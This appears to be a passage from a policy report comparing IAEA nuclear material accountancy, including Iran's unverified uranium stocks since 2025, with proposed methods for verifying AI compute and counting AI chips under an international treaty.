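The IAEA's expected uncertainties date from the 1970s and reflect what bulk plants can achieve in normal operation. Each is a relative standard deviation, and the corresponding figure in kilograms is called σ (sigma). If no material has been diverted, a plant's material unaccounted for (MUF) should be within one σ of zero about two-thirds of the time. The table shows how much material a plant or store can handle before σ reaches one significant quantity, roughly the amount needed for a bomb.

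| Type of plant or store | Expected uncertainty | Amount at which σ equals one significant quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium fuel fabrication (4.5% enriched) | 0.3% | 556 tonnes of uranium |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 1,600 kg of plutonium |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 800 kg of plutonium |
| Scrap store holding plutonium | 4% | 200 kg of plutonium |
| Waste store holding plutonium | 25% | 32 kg of plutonium |

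The accounts work well for the uranium fuel plant above. One significant quantity of low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of uranium-235, which is contained in about 1,670 kg of uranium at 4.5% enrichment. This is more than five times the plant's σ of 300 kg, so a loss of that size would almost certainly be detected.

Nuclear material is much harder to account for at a large reprocessing plant. Suppose the plant separates 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, roughly the design capacity of the plant Japan has been building at Rokkasho. With 1% uncertainty, σ is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

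The IAEA has to decide how much material unaccounted for (MUF) should trigger an alarm. If it accepts false alarms in 5% of years at a plant where nothing has been taken, the threshold is 1.645 standard deviations, or about 132 kg, assuming the errors are normally distributed. Someone who took 8 kg, one significant quantity, would then trigger the alarm only 6% of the time, barely above the false alarm rate. They would have to take about 263 kg, nearly 33 significant quantities, for the chance of an alarm to reach 95%.

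Lowering the threshold to 8 kg would raise the chance of catching that thief to 50%, but a plant where nothing had been stolen would then set off an alarm in 46% of years. Each alarm could mean stopping the plant, cleaning out equipment and measuring everything again, and a government that faced this almost every other year would soon stop taking the alarms seriously. The IAEA can reduce both kinds of error only by measuring better or by using evidence other than the material balance.

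A State could exploit measurement uncertainty by taking amounts too small to stand out, which the IAEA calls diversion into MUF (material unaccounted for). It could also falsify the account, for example by recording 10 kg of plutonium in a waste drum that contains 5 kg. The books would then balance, so inspectors would have to measure the drum themselves to detect the false entry.

### Seals, cameras and monthly balances

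Containment and surveillance help because even if measurement error conceals the theft of 8 kg of plutonium, the thief still has to get it out of the building. Operators separate plutonium in heavily shielded cells with few openings, so cameras and radiation monitors at those openings can cover most of the ways out. These instruments give inspectors reason to think that no plutonium has left without passing them, though they can't measure how much is inside.

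Seals also let inspectors rely on an earlier measurement. If inspectors have weighed and sealed a container, they can check the seal at the next visit and leave the container closed. Similarly, at power reactors that run for about 18 months between refuellings, IAEA inspectors can do their yearly check without opening the core if it has stayed sealed since the last check. They look at the fuel the next time the operator opens the core. Inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. If a seal breaks or a camera fails, they may have to measure the material again.

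Another remedy is to close the balance more often. In near real time accountancy, the operator keeps a detailed running inventory for the IAEA and estimates the material inside equipment where it cannot be measured directly. If the plant that handles 8,000 kg a year closed a balance every month, each balance would cover about 667 kg. If σ were 1% of that amount, it would be 6.7 kg, slightly less than one significant quantity.

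The benefit is smaller than this suggests, because twelve balances give twelve chances of a false alarm. To keep the risk of a false alarm at 5% for the whole year, the monthly threshold has to be about 17.5 kg. With that threshold, someone who took 24 kg in one month would set off an alarm 83% of the time, compared with 9% under a yearly balance. But if they took 2 kg a month for a year, the chance of any alarm would be only about 11%. Even these figures overstate the chance of detection with monthly balances, because the errors in measuring the opening and closing stock don't shrink when the period is shorter.

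Inspectors can also add up the material unaccounted for (MUF) over several periods to look for a slow loss. This works best when measurement errors vary at random and partly cancel out, because a scale that always reads slightly high will produce a growing total that looks like theft.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

The equation assumes that matter is conserved. Uranium can change from gas to powder or end up in a filter, but it does not disappear, so a kilogram that entered the area and did not leave must still be there. Nuclear reactions are the exception, because a reactor turns some uranium into plutonium and splits some of both into lighter elements.

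INFCIRC/153 treats the nuclear material a reactor makes as an increase ("nuclear production") and the material it destroys as a decrease ("nuclear loss"). The operator calculates both from records of the reactor's power and the position of each fuel element, so the method assumes that these calculations can be done. Decay during storage needs its own entry. Plutonium-241 has a half-life of about 14 years, so a store with 100 kg of it loses nearly 5 kg in a year without any theft.

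Errors in these estimates led to a large discrepancy at Japan's Tokai reprocessing plant. In January 2003 the Japanese government said the plant had separated about 206 kg less plutonium than expected over about 25 years. It later reduced the unexplained part to 59 kg, after allowing for decay and revising its estimates of how much plutonium had gone into waste. That was more than seven significant quantities, though under 1% of all the plutonium the plant had handled.

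The last assumption is that past transfers leave a stock that inspectors can measure today. An inspector who arrives a year late but is given access can still weigh the plutonium and compare the result with the records. A computation finished last year leaves no comparable stock to measure.

### Iran's uranium since June 2025

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States attacked three of them on 22 June. The IAEA stopped inspections when the attacks began and had decided by the end of June to withdraw all its inspectors. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026), a report to its Board dated 4 June, estimates that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025. Most of it was in the form of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants use.

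| Enrichment | Uranium (kg) | Uranium-235, at most (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| Hexafluoride, up to 2% | 2,391.1 | 48 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 5% | 6,024.4 | 301 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 20% | 184.1 | 37 |
| Hexafluoride, up to 60% | 440.9 | 265 |
| Other forms | 834.4 | not stated |

The uranium enriched to 60% made up 5% of the hexafluoride by weight, but about 40% of its uranium-235. One significant quantity of highly enriched uranium contains 25 kg of uranium-235, so Iran's 440.9 kg of 60% material amounted to a little over ten. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of it. The total was an estimate even on the first day, because the IAEA had to work it out from the last information Iran had provided, its own earlier checks and the plants' past operating records.

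The IAEA's next available figures were unchanged because nobody had measured the material. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* describes a restricted IAEA report of 13 November 2026. By then, 17 months after the first attack, the IAEA still could not verify the state or location of the 440.9 kg, or of 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. These two figures add up to the June estimate for hexafluoride and exclude the other forms.

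The IAEA has an estimate of PB but no X, Y or PE, so it can't calculate a MUF. This is different from finding that nearly ten tonnes are missing. The November report states that the IAEA "is not able to conclude that there has been no diversion", which does not accuse Iran of diverting anything. The situation is still worrying, because the IAEA estimates that a State with all the necessary plants ready could turn pure compounds of highly enriched uranium into metal bomb parts in one to three weeks. Iran's plants may be in no condition to do this, but inspectors can't check that either.

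Iran must send the IAEA a special report if unusual events may have caused a loss of nuclear material, or if damage to the material's containment has made unauthorised removal possible. The IAEA reminded Iran of this in November 2025, and in February 2026 Iran replied that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The same month, the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic in satellite images of the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium hexafluoride enriched to 20% and 60%. The images can justify a request to visit, but they can't show whether a truck carried uranium or building material. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February.

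Inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant in June 2026, and The Business Times reports two more visits in the three months before the November report. On these visits they could check the plant against its own account, but not the hexafluoride, which is recorded in other accounts.

If Iran let the inspectors back in, they could still recover much of the information they have lost. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, so two years in a tunnel would not measurably change the quantity. Inspectors could weigh any intact cylinders and measure the enrichment of the uranium inside. Further enrichment would also show up in the accounts, because Iran could make more 60% enriched uranium from its declared stock only by using up some of its less enriched uranium. This check would miss undeclared uranium from elsewhere, because it was never in the accounts.

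Broken cylinders would be harder to account for. If Iran said that 100 kg of the 60% enriched uranium was mixed into rubble, and inspectors could measure it only to within 25%, as with stored waste, the uncertainty would be 25 kg of uranium. That amount would contain about 15 kg of uranium-235, more than half a significant quantity. Even an honest report of a loss could then be impossible to confirm.

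For some other items, the gap may be permanent. Iran has kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since February 2021, when it stopped allowing many of the extra checks under the 2015 nuclear deal. In June 2022 it also ordered the removal of the IAEA's cameras and monitoring equipment for those checks. The IAEA then lost track of Iran's production and stocks of centrifuges, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate. The IAEA (2025) says "it will not be possible to restore" this knowledge. Inspectors could count every centrifuge that Iran showed them, but they would have no reliable production record to compare the count with.

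The IAEA has not been able to begin accounting for any nuclear material at the enrichment plant that Iran declared at Isfahan in June 2025. Inspectors had planned their first visit for 13 June, the day the attacks started. According to the November 2026 report, quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*, the IAEA does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

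## Why computation has no material balance

Inspectors who regained access to Iran's enriched uranium could still weigh it. If the operator of a large AI data centre kept inspectors out for 17 months, the inspectors could count the chips when they returned. But little in the building, apart from records the operator had chosen to keep, would show how many operations the chips had performed in the meantime.

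The argument that computation cannot have a material balance runs as follows:

1. A material balance needs measured transfers and a physical inventory, and the inventory has to consist of something that lasts until someone measures it.
2. Unused computing capacity does not last. A chip that stands idle on Monday cannot do Monday's operations on Tuesday.
3. Finished operations do not last either. The chip turns electricity into heat, the cooling system carries the heat away, and new intermediate results overwrite the old ones.
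4. The model weights do last, but they are no measure of the work. A model with 70 billion weights fills the same 140 gigabytes whether the developer trained it on one trillion tokens or fifteen trillion. Anyone with access can copy the file without using up the original.
5. Nothing therefore corresponds to the physical inventory that closes the books.

Inspectors could roughly estimate how much computation went into a model from its performance, because performance tends to improve predictably with scale. They would need to see the model, though, and an operator who had trained one in secret would not show it to them.

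Without opening and closing stocks, the equation for material unaccounted for (MUF) reduces to comparing a record of the operations the chips performed with a record of those the operator declared. This comparison can still be useful. An electricity company stores almost none of the power it sends to a district, but it can detect theft by comparing that power with the readings from customers' meters, because it has meters at both ends. For an AI cluster, inspectors would need a reliable figure for the total operations performed and a way to check the declared uses without relying on the operator's word.

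### One cluster's books for a year

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing the computation that cloud companies supply to each customer. The paper calculates this computation by multiplying a chip's peak rate, its utilisation (the share of that peak achieved), the seconds in use and the number of chips. For 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, running all year at 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

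Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI needed about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-4, which is 1.6% of this cluster's total for the year. A 1.6% error in the cluster's accounts could therefore conceal a training run of that size, which the whole cluster could complete in just under six days. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban a run at 10²⁴ FLOP, which is only 0.08% of the year's total, or about seven hours of computation by the whole cluster.

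Utilisation is the least certain number in the calculation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a range from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, the hardware and the quality of the programming. If an inspector recorded 40% and the true figure was 41%, the recorded total would be about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP too low.

Nuclear accounts have errors of similar importance. At the reprocessing plant that handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, a 1% uncertainty comes to ten significant quantities. A 1% uncertainty in the cluster's total would come to almost 13 runs at the draft treaty's limit. But if the plutonium account looks wrong, the operator can measure the material again, which isn't possible with computation.

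### What a perfect meter would add

If every chip had a tamper-proof counter that recorded each operation exactly, the error in the total would fall to zero, and the operator could no longer claim that busy chips had been idle. Inspectors would still not know what the operations were for. If the operator declared the whole year's 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP as inference but used 2% of it for a secret training run, the recorded total would still match the declared total.

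A perfect counter would also have to work without interruption. If the counters failed for a week, the cluster could perform 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, more than it took to train GPT-4, and no later measurement could show how much it had actually performed. By contrast, if an IAEA seal on a plutonium container breaks, inspectors can open the container and weigh the contents.

Exact counters are also not yet available. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates on-chip operation counters as still requiring research and development. It cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for leading chip firms to develop such mechanisms, and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. H100s already have performance counters designed for finding faults, but an operator can access them through the chip's own control software, so they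 are weak evidence against an operator who wants to cheat.

### Enrichment work and reactor power

An enrichment plant's capacity, like a chip's, is lost if nobody uses it. The industry measures the effort of enriching uranium in separative work units, and a centrifuge can do a certain number of them a year. Inspectors can still check what the plant has done, because the work changes material that they can weigh.

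An enrichment plant takes in uranium (the feed) and separates it into a more enriched product and depleted leftovers called tails. Suppose its books for one year show:

| Stream | Uranium (kg) | Enrichment | Uranium-235 (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed | 9,220 | 0.711% | 65.6 |
| Product | 1,000 | 4.5% | 45.0 |
| Tails | 8,220 | 0.25% | 20.6 |

The total uranium balances, and so does the uranium-235. From the same figures, an inspector can work out how much enrichment the plant did:

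Separative work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1) × ln(x / (1 − x))

P, T and F are the weights of product, tails and feed, and p, t and f are their enrichments as fractions. The answer here is about 6,900 units. If the centrifuges could have done 10,000, inspectors would want to know whether the other 3,100 were idle capacity or undeclared work. Undeclared work would need uranium, and if the operator took it from declared stock, the balance would show a loss. The balance would not cover uranium from an undeclared source, as in Iran's case.

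Training has a similar formula. At six operations per weight per token, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The weights are the product and the text is a kind of feed, but training does not use up the text and leaves no tails. If the developer claimed to have used only 5 trillion tokens, the calculated work would fall by two-thirds, but the weights file would be the same size. An enrichment operator who understated the feed by two-thirds would have more product and tails than the declared feed could yield.

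A nuclear reactor is a closer parallel, because inspectors estimate plutonium production from a record of past activity. Each fission releases roughly the same amount of energy, so a reactor's heat output indicates how many fissions have occurred. A reactor fuelled with natural uranium makes very roughly 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day of heat. Running at 30 megawatts for 300 days, it would make about 8 kg, or one significant quantity. The exact ratio depends on the fuel and the design, but the operator cannot change the energy of a fission. The irradiated fuel also remains, so inspectors can check the declared elements later.

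Every operation on a chip uses energy, but the amount varies too widely for electricity use to play the same part for chips as heat does for reactors. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that an operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, could use from 0.8 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the number format. The operator chooses the format, so the same amount of electricity could support very different amounts of computation.

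From these measurements, Kimpson and colleagues calculated how much hidden work inspectors with a perfect power meter could fail to rule out, as a share of what the machine could have done at full speed in its declared number format. In the worst case the share was 1.16, which can exceed one because hidden work may use a faster format. This upper bound combines assumptions that might not all hold at once, but they also constructed a schedule that hid a share of at least 0.41. When they allowed inspectors the most additional checks, including rerunning the declared work under known conditions, the bound fell to 0.059.

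If that best figure held for the cluster of 100,000 chips, which could do about 3.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at full speed, a power meter could still fail to detect 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP of undeclared work, more than nine times the estimate for GPT-4. The comparison is only illustrative, because the experiments used the energy counter inside an A100 rather than external meters on a modern cluster. They also assumed that the declared work had taken place, which a power meter cannot confirm by itself.

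If the declared work keeps the machine fully occupied, the bound on hidden work falls to zero, because no time is left for anything else. Hidden work needs idle capacity, so an agreement could require operators to switch idle chips off. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes further. It would require chips to be off wherever verification could not give enough assurance, and inspectors or other approved means would continually confirm that they were off.

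### Current and network traffic

Power is better evidence of what kind of work a chip is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) used a sensor clamped to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 to record 23.4 hours of idling, inference and training. A statistical model was fitted only to recordings of permitted work (inference and idling). It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows of prohibited training, including training disguised in five ways. When run as a continuous monitor, it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden by alternating it with inference on the chip, typically within three seconds.

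The main advantage of this method over earlier classifiers is that it needs no examples of cheating. Kimpson cites one classifier that was 98% accurate overall but detected only 43% of the training disguised by a method missing from its examples. His own test has a different weakness, because inspectors must first record the permitted work on the operator's chips. If they accidentally leave out a permitted task, the monitor usually raises constant alarms and they notice. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the monitor can learn to accept training and raise no alarm.

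The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At the same rate, 100,000 chips would produce over 11,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore isolated alarms and look for alarms on many chips at once, since a large training run needs many chips or a long time. How well that would work is unknown, because the test used one chip and a small model with 168 million weights. Even if it works, this method would identify training without measuring how much took place.

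Network traffic comes closer to the measured transfers in a material balance. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device on every data link between a cluster and the outside world. The device would record hashes of everything that passed through it. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data, and the inspectors would keep only the hashes. Inspectors could later pick a hash and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where rerunning the declared work would show whether it produced that data.

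Such spot checks work well against widespread lying. If a fraction p of the records is false and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of records were false, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of detecting it, however many records there are. If each record stood for the same amount of computation, 0.1% of the cluster's year would be about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly above the draft treaty's limit. Random checks would be much less likely to catch a cheat who could put the whole run into a few large false records.

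The device is still a design, though its designers think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months. It would make it hard to send the results of a secret computation out of the cluster through the cables, much as cameras on the doors of a plutonium plant watch the exits. It would not directly stop or measure the computation itself. The analogy breaks down when a secret model is useful to its owner without leaving the building.

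### Compute accounting

No single signal is enough, so the more detailed proposals combine several. In compute accounting, as Baker and colleagues use the term, inspectors estimate how much computing a cluster did, verify what the operator says it did, and check that the verified work accounts for a high enough share of the total. Scher and Thiergart state the aim in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). The operator keeps a register of what the chips were doing, and inspectors check that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden run.

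Chip-hours are a sensible unit because nobody can create more of them without more chips. The 100,000 chips provide 876 million chip-hours a year, whatever software they run. Inspectors could use electricity meters on the servers to count the hours when the chips were active, and cameras and tamper-evident seals to protect the meters. At 40% utilisation, a GPT-4-sized run would take about 14 million chip-hours, and a run at the draft treaty's limit would take about 700,000.

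Baker and colleagues set out three ways to compare the declared work with the total:

| Method | Total estimated by inspectors | Part explained by declared work | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume efficient use | Active chip-hours | Declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × assumed utilisation) | Choosing the right utilisation |
| Estimate operations from sensors | Operations performed, from power and other readings | Declared operations × an allowed ratio for repeated work | Energy per operation varies |
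| Match physical signatures | Active chip-hours | Hours in which power or traffic fits the verified work | The operator might imitate the pattern |

The second method needs the ratio because a chip may repeat part of a calculation during training when that is quicker than fetching the stored result. The sensors detect the repeated operations, but the developer's count of the operations the model needs excludes them. In inference the two counts normally agree, so the method is easier to apply there.

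Choosing which utilisation to assume, like setting the alarm threshold for missing plutonium, means trading false alarms against missed diversion. Suppose the cluster's operator honestly declares 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, achieved at 40% utilisation. If inspectors assume that a competent operator would reach 50%, the declared work accounts for only 701 million of the 876 million chip-hours. The other 175 million would be enough for nearly 16 runs the size of GPT-4's, so an honest operator would come under suspicion. If inspectors assume 40% but the operator has secretly learned to reach 50%, the operator can finish the declared work in four-fifths of the time and use the rest for those 16 runs, and inspectors would find no discrepancy.

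Inspectors could narrow the gap by studying what similar clusters achieve. Baker and colleagues also suggest helping inefficient operators reach the assumed level, and watching for changes in the chips' power patterns that might accompany a secret improvement. The 2026 tests are more relevant to the other two methods. The A100 work suggests that power readings alone give poor estimates of operations, while Kimpson's result gives some support to matching signatures.

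All three methods depend on checking the declared work, which inspectors would do by rerunning samples of it. For training, they would take two neighbouring snapshots of the model and repeat the computation between them. For inference, they would rerun a random selection of users' requests. The rerun has to match closely, so the operator must record random settings and control small differences in rounding. Inspectors also need to check for exaggerated declarations, because an operator might overstate its work to explain hours spent on something else, much as a nuclear plant might overstate the plutonium in a waste drum.

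Stored snapshots, requests and answers are the closest thing computation has to a physical inventory, because they last and an inspector can pick one at random and test it. Baker and colleagues estimate that keeping the data for inference would add only about 0.01% to the cost of inference. But unlike uranium in a store, which is there whether or not the operator keeps records, this data exists only if the operator saves it, and it covers only declared work.

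Rerunning computations also requires a suitable place, because AI companies would not hand their models to foreign inspectors. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified and that can run the checks without revealing private information, and specialised verification hardware in the ordinary data centres. They judge that rules on data-centre computation could be verifiable after five years of serious effort. In making this judgement, they already assume that AI methods may improve rapidly and that governments will use AI for military and intelligence work.

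Baker and colleagues write, in a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed, that operators could probably get round the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Compute accounting also covers only clusters that inspectors know about, so inspectors need other ways to find the chips. Scher and Thiergart think that more intrusive access, such as physical inspection of data centres, could often replace technology that isn't ready. Ansari rates the simplest evidence, cloud companies' billing records and coarse power monitoring, as usable now. However, the billing records come from the companies themselves, and a customer can divide its work among several of them.

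### Objections to the nuclear analogy

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" rarely argue directly from computation's lack of a material inventory, but some come close. According to Digital Watch's *Should IAEA inspire AI governance?*, the reasons Stewart (2023) gives in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* include AI's intangible nature, which makes it difficult to safeguard like nuclear material, and the dominant role of private companies. *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) also stresses how different the two technologies are.

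The objection is right about models and algorithms but weaker for the computing behind them. In Baker and colleagues' comparison of the resources that AI needs, datasets and algorithms take up almost no space, and electricity and water have too many other uses, whereas high-end AI chips are fairly specialised and fill large buildings. Inspectors can therefore start by looking for chips, without having to look at everything else. This does not restore the material balance, because the operations that the chips perform are not tangible.

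Stewart's other objection is political. He argues that States act together only once they agree that a threat is real and what it is, and in 2023 he thought nobody had yet established how AI could destroy the world. Baker and colleagues reply in effect that such a consensus could form quickly after an attack or a near miss, as cooperation did after the Cuban Missile Crisis. That is possible, but nobody can build verification hardware in the weeks after a crisis. Their reply is therefore a good argument for developing the hardware early, though it does little to show that States would accept it.

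Horowitz and Kahn, in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), give three reasons for rejecting the comparison. AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. It has no input that a few countries can withhold, as they can plutonium and enriched uranium. And a country either has a nuclear weapon or does not, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually with performance. They would prefer to build on standards bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

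Their point about inputs is strongest as an argument against export controls. They describe the nuclear system as an export cartel and argue that a cartel over chips would not last. Smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese firms may learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number needed. Ansari views export controls more favourably, and lists the ability to restrict access to chips among the reasons governing compute is feasible. But he also thinks that the period in which a few firms control production is ending, and that it may last only about as long as it takes to develop the necessary hardware.

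However, safeguards accounts do not depend on a cartel. Japan has large amounts of plutonium, and the IAEA still counts it. Similarly, China and the United States could each make millions of chips and still let inspectors check how the chips were used. The lack of a material balance is the more serious problem for such an agreement, because it would remain even if every chip came from one factory and had a known address.

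For everyday inspection, the breadth of AI's uses matters more than the cartel argument. A reprocessing plant does one job, but a data centre may run medical research and a chatbot on the same day, and inspectors would have to check both without learning the details. This makes verification more expensive and intrusive. These difficulties don't rule out a limit on very large training runs, which only a few organisations can afford.

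### Is there a significant quantity of compute?

Horowitz and Kahn's third reason raises the question of how large an error any accounting system can tolerate. The IAEA measures this against the significant quantity, which has fixed values for plutonium and uranium. By contrast, Kamel (2024) concludes in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy* that a significant quantity in compute "will always be a moving target" because it depends on algorithms.

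The nuclear figure is also partly a convention. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council argued in the 1990s that 8 kg of plutonium was far too high, because a skilled designer could make a bomb with much less. The IAEA kept the number. But if 8 kg is too high, the factor by which it is too high stays about the same every year, because the physics of a chain reaction does not change.

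For compute, the error would grow relative to the amount that has to be detected. If methods improve threefold a year, the rate Scher and colleagues cite, an ability that took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 7 × 10²⁴ after one year and 8 × 10²² after five. To detect that much computation, the accounts for the 100,000 chips would have to be accurate to 1.6% at first, 0.5% after one year and 0.007% after five. No conceivable set of power meters would be accurate to 0.007%. The rate of improvement is uncertain and may not last, but a much slower rate would only postpone the problem.

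At the same time, the largest training runs keep growing. Ansari cites a doubling about every six months, and a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10²⁶ FLOP. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers has to rise with the size of their runs, or it will soon apply to many ordinary companies. But keeping a particular dangerous ability out of reach requires lowering the threshold as methods improve, so one number cannot serve both purposes for long.

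The amount of computation a developer needs also depends on which models are already available. A State needs roughly another 8 kg of plutonium for a second bomb, but a developer can copy a finished model with almost no computation. It can also take a model that someone else has published and train it further with a small fraction of the original computation. A leaked model could therefore lower the amount needed overnight.

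A treaty could still set a working figure and revise it on a schedule, as long as everyone understood it as a policy choice and not a physical constant. It would also need to say how quickly inspectors must detect a violation. The IAEA bases its timing on how long a State would need to turn material into bomb parts, which is at least several days. On today's largest clusters, a run at the draft treaty's limit would take hours, so even a perfect yearly balance would arrive long after the model was finished.

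## Counting AI chips as items

An inspector can count AI chips, which stay in their racks, but the operations they perform leave nothing to measure. Each chip is a separate object with its own serial number, and a few factories make most of the advanced ones. An operator can therefore account for chips in whole units, much as a power station accounts for its fuel assemblies, and a difference of even one needs an explanation.

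In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Baker describes how an international body could verify States' accounts of their AI chips, mostly with methods that inspectors have already used on missiles and nuclear material. Each State would report the location, specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory, and of the machines that make them. Data-centre-quality chips would be allowed only in factories, data centres, storage sites and destruction plants, or in transit between them for a limited time. Baker presents this scheme as evidence that reliable verification is possible, but does not recommend it as policy.

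### The opening list

A chip accounting area could be any set of rooms where the operator records every chip that enters or leaves and can count every chip inside. Like a material balance area, it could span several buildings.

The obvious starting point for the account is the hardware inventory report proposed by Krawec, which either the AI developer or the company running the data centre could submit. But the report also covers so much other equipment that a shorter list would work better. Technicians often replace storage drives, and each unrecorded swap would create an irrelevant discrepancy. The account need only list each chip's serial number, model, condition and position, and the design questionnaire can cover the rest of the equipment.

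The list should count chips rather than servers. A typical H100 server contains eight chips, so an operator could remove two from each of a hundred servers without changing the number of servers. Nuclear inspectors have the same problem with fuel assemblies, because someone can pull out single rods without removing the assembly, and the IAEA has a scanner that can detect one missing rod. A server can report how many chips it contains, but inspectors would have to open a few servers to check that the reports were genuine.

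A printed serial number is easy to copy. H100s also contain a secret cryptographic key, which an inspector can test by sending the chip a random number and checking the signature it returns. According to Scher and Thiergart, someone who extracted the key could impersonate the chip. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to reveal tampering, as IAEA seals do, because preventing it entirely is too high a standard.

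### A year's account for three buildings

Suppose a company's cluster occupies Hall A, Hall B and a workshop that unpacks new chips and deals with failed ones. Its account for the year has five steps:

1. The company and the inspectors agree on an opening list of 72,000 chips.
2. The workshop receives 12,000 new chips and checks their serial numbers against the manufacturer's list.
3. The workshop sends 11,000 chips to the halls, which send back 3,000 failed ones.
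4. The workshop returns 2,000 failed chips to the manufacturer and destroys 600 while an inspector watches.
5. The company counts everything again.

| | Hall A | Hall B | Workshop | Whole area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening list | 40,000 | 30,000 | 2,000 | 72,000 |
| Received from outside | 0 | 0 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Moved in from the other buildings | 5,000 | 6,000 | 3,000 | cancels out |
| Moved out to the other buildings | 1,800 | 1,200 | 11,000 | cancels out |
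| Returned to the manufacturer | 0 | 0 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Destroyed | 0 | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Should be there | 43,200 | 34,800 | 3,400 | 81,400 |
| Closing count | 43,200 | 34,736 | 3,400 | 81,336 |
| **Missing** | **0** | **64** | **0** | **64** |

Hall B is 64 chips short. Inspectors might find from the serial numbers that all 64 came from eight neighbouring servers, and could start investigating there. The loss is less than 0.1% of the cluster but four times what the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, 64 H100s could reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about six months.

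If Hall B had sent the chips for repair and someone had forgotten to record it, the workshop would have 64 more chips than its records listed, but the total for the whole area would still balance. The total shows whether chips have left the area, and the counts for each building show where to look. One account with three counting points provides both, and the company doesn't have to file a formal report each time a chip moves between buildings.

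To avoid leaving a gap, a dishonest company could falsely record the 64 chips as failures sent to the workshop, but the workshop would then have to account for them. If the company claimed to have returned 2,064 chips to the manufacturer, the manufacturer's records would show 2,000. If it claimed to have destroyed 664, the inspector's notes would show 600. Each false entry moves the discrepancy to another record until it reaches one that someone else keeps, so the accounting is only as reliable as the independent records of chips leaving the inventory.

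### Scrapping and shipping

Of the ways a chip can leave the inventory, destruction is the easiest to abuse, because a chip reported as scrapped never has to appear anywhere again. Baker proposes that inspectors and unattended cameras monitor the destruction. Operators could instead store old chips until they are obsolete and then destroy them. This is a weak substitute for monitoring, because an old chip still performs as many operations as before, and better training methods make each operation more useful.

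Nuclear accounts also have a category called retained waste, for material that seems unrecoverable and stays in storage. It remains under safeguards but is no longer counted in the area's inventory. Chip accounts should not have an equivalent category, because a chip that fails too often for a large training run may still handle smaller jobs. A failed chip should stay on the list until an inspector has seen it destroyed or the manufacturer has confirmed its return.

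Inspectors would check shipments by matching the sender's serial numbers with the receiver's. The IAEA's twice-yearly matching reports would be much too slow for chips, which can complete a forbidden run in days, so a receiver would need to confirm delivery within a few days. Baker suggests putting cameras and GPS devices on the vehicles.

An operator could also claim that the chips an inspector asked to see had left the day before. Baker therefore proposes that data centres and stores be required to keep chips for a minimum period after receiving them. The IAEA uses a similar measure called "mailbox declarations", in which an operator commits to an entry before it knows whether inspectors are coming.

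### Sampling, seals and cameras

Inspectors would not need to check every chip. The IAEA estimates how many items to test with this formula:

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

N is the number of items on the list, D is the number missing, and β is the acceptable risk that inspectors detect none of the missing items. With 81,400 chips on the list and a 10% risk, inspectors would need to check about 190 chips to detect at least one missing chip if 1,000 were missing, about 2,900 if 64 were missing, and about 10,900 if 16 were missing.

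These checks test whether each chip on the list is present. Inspectors also have to check that every chip in the racks is on the list, because an undeclared chip may be hidden among thousands of declared ones. A surplus is as serious as a shortage, since it means that chips have arrived from an unrecorded source.

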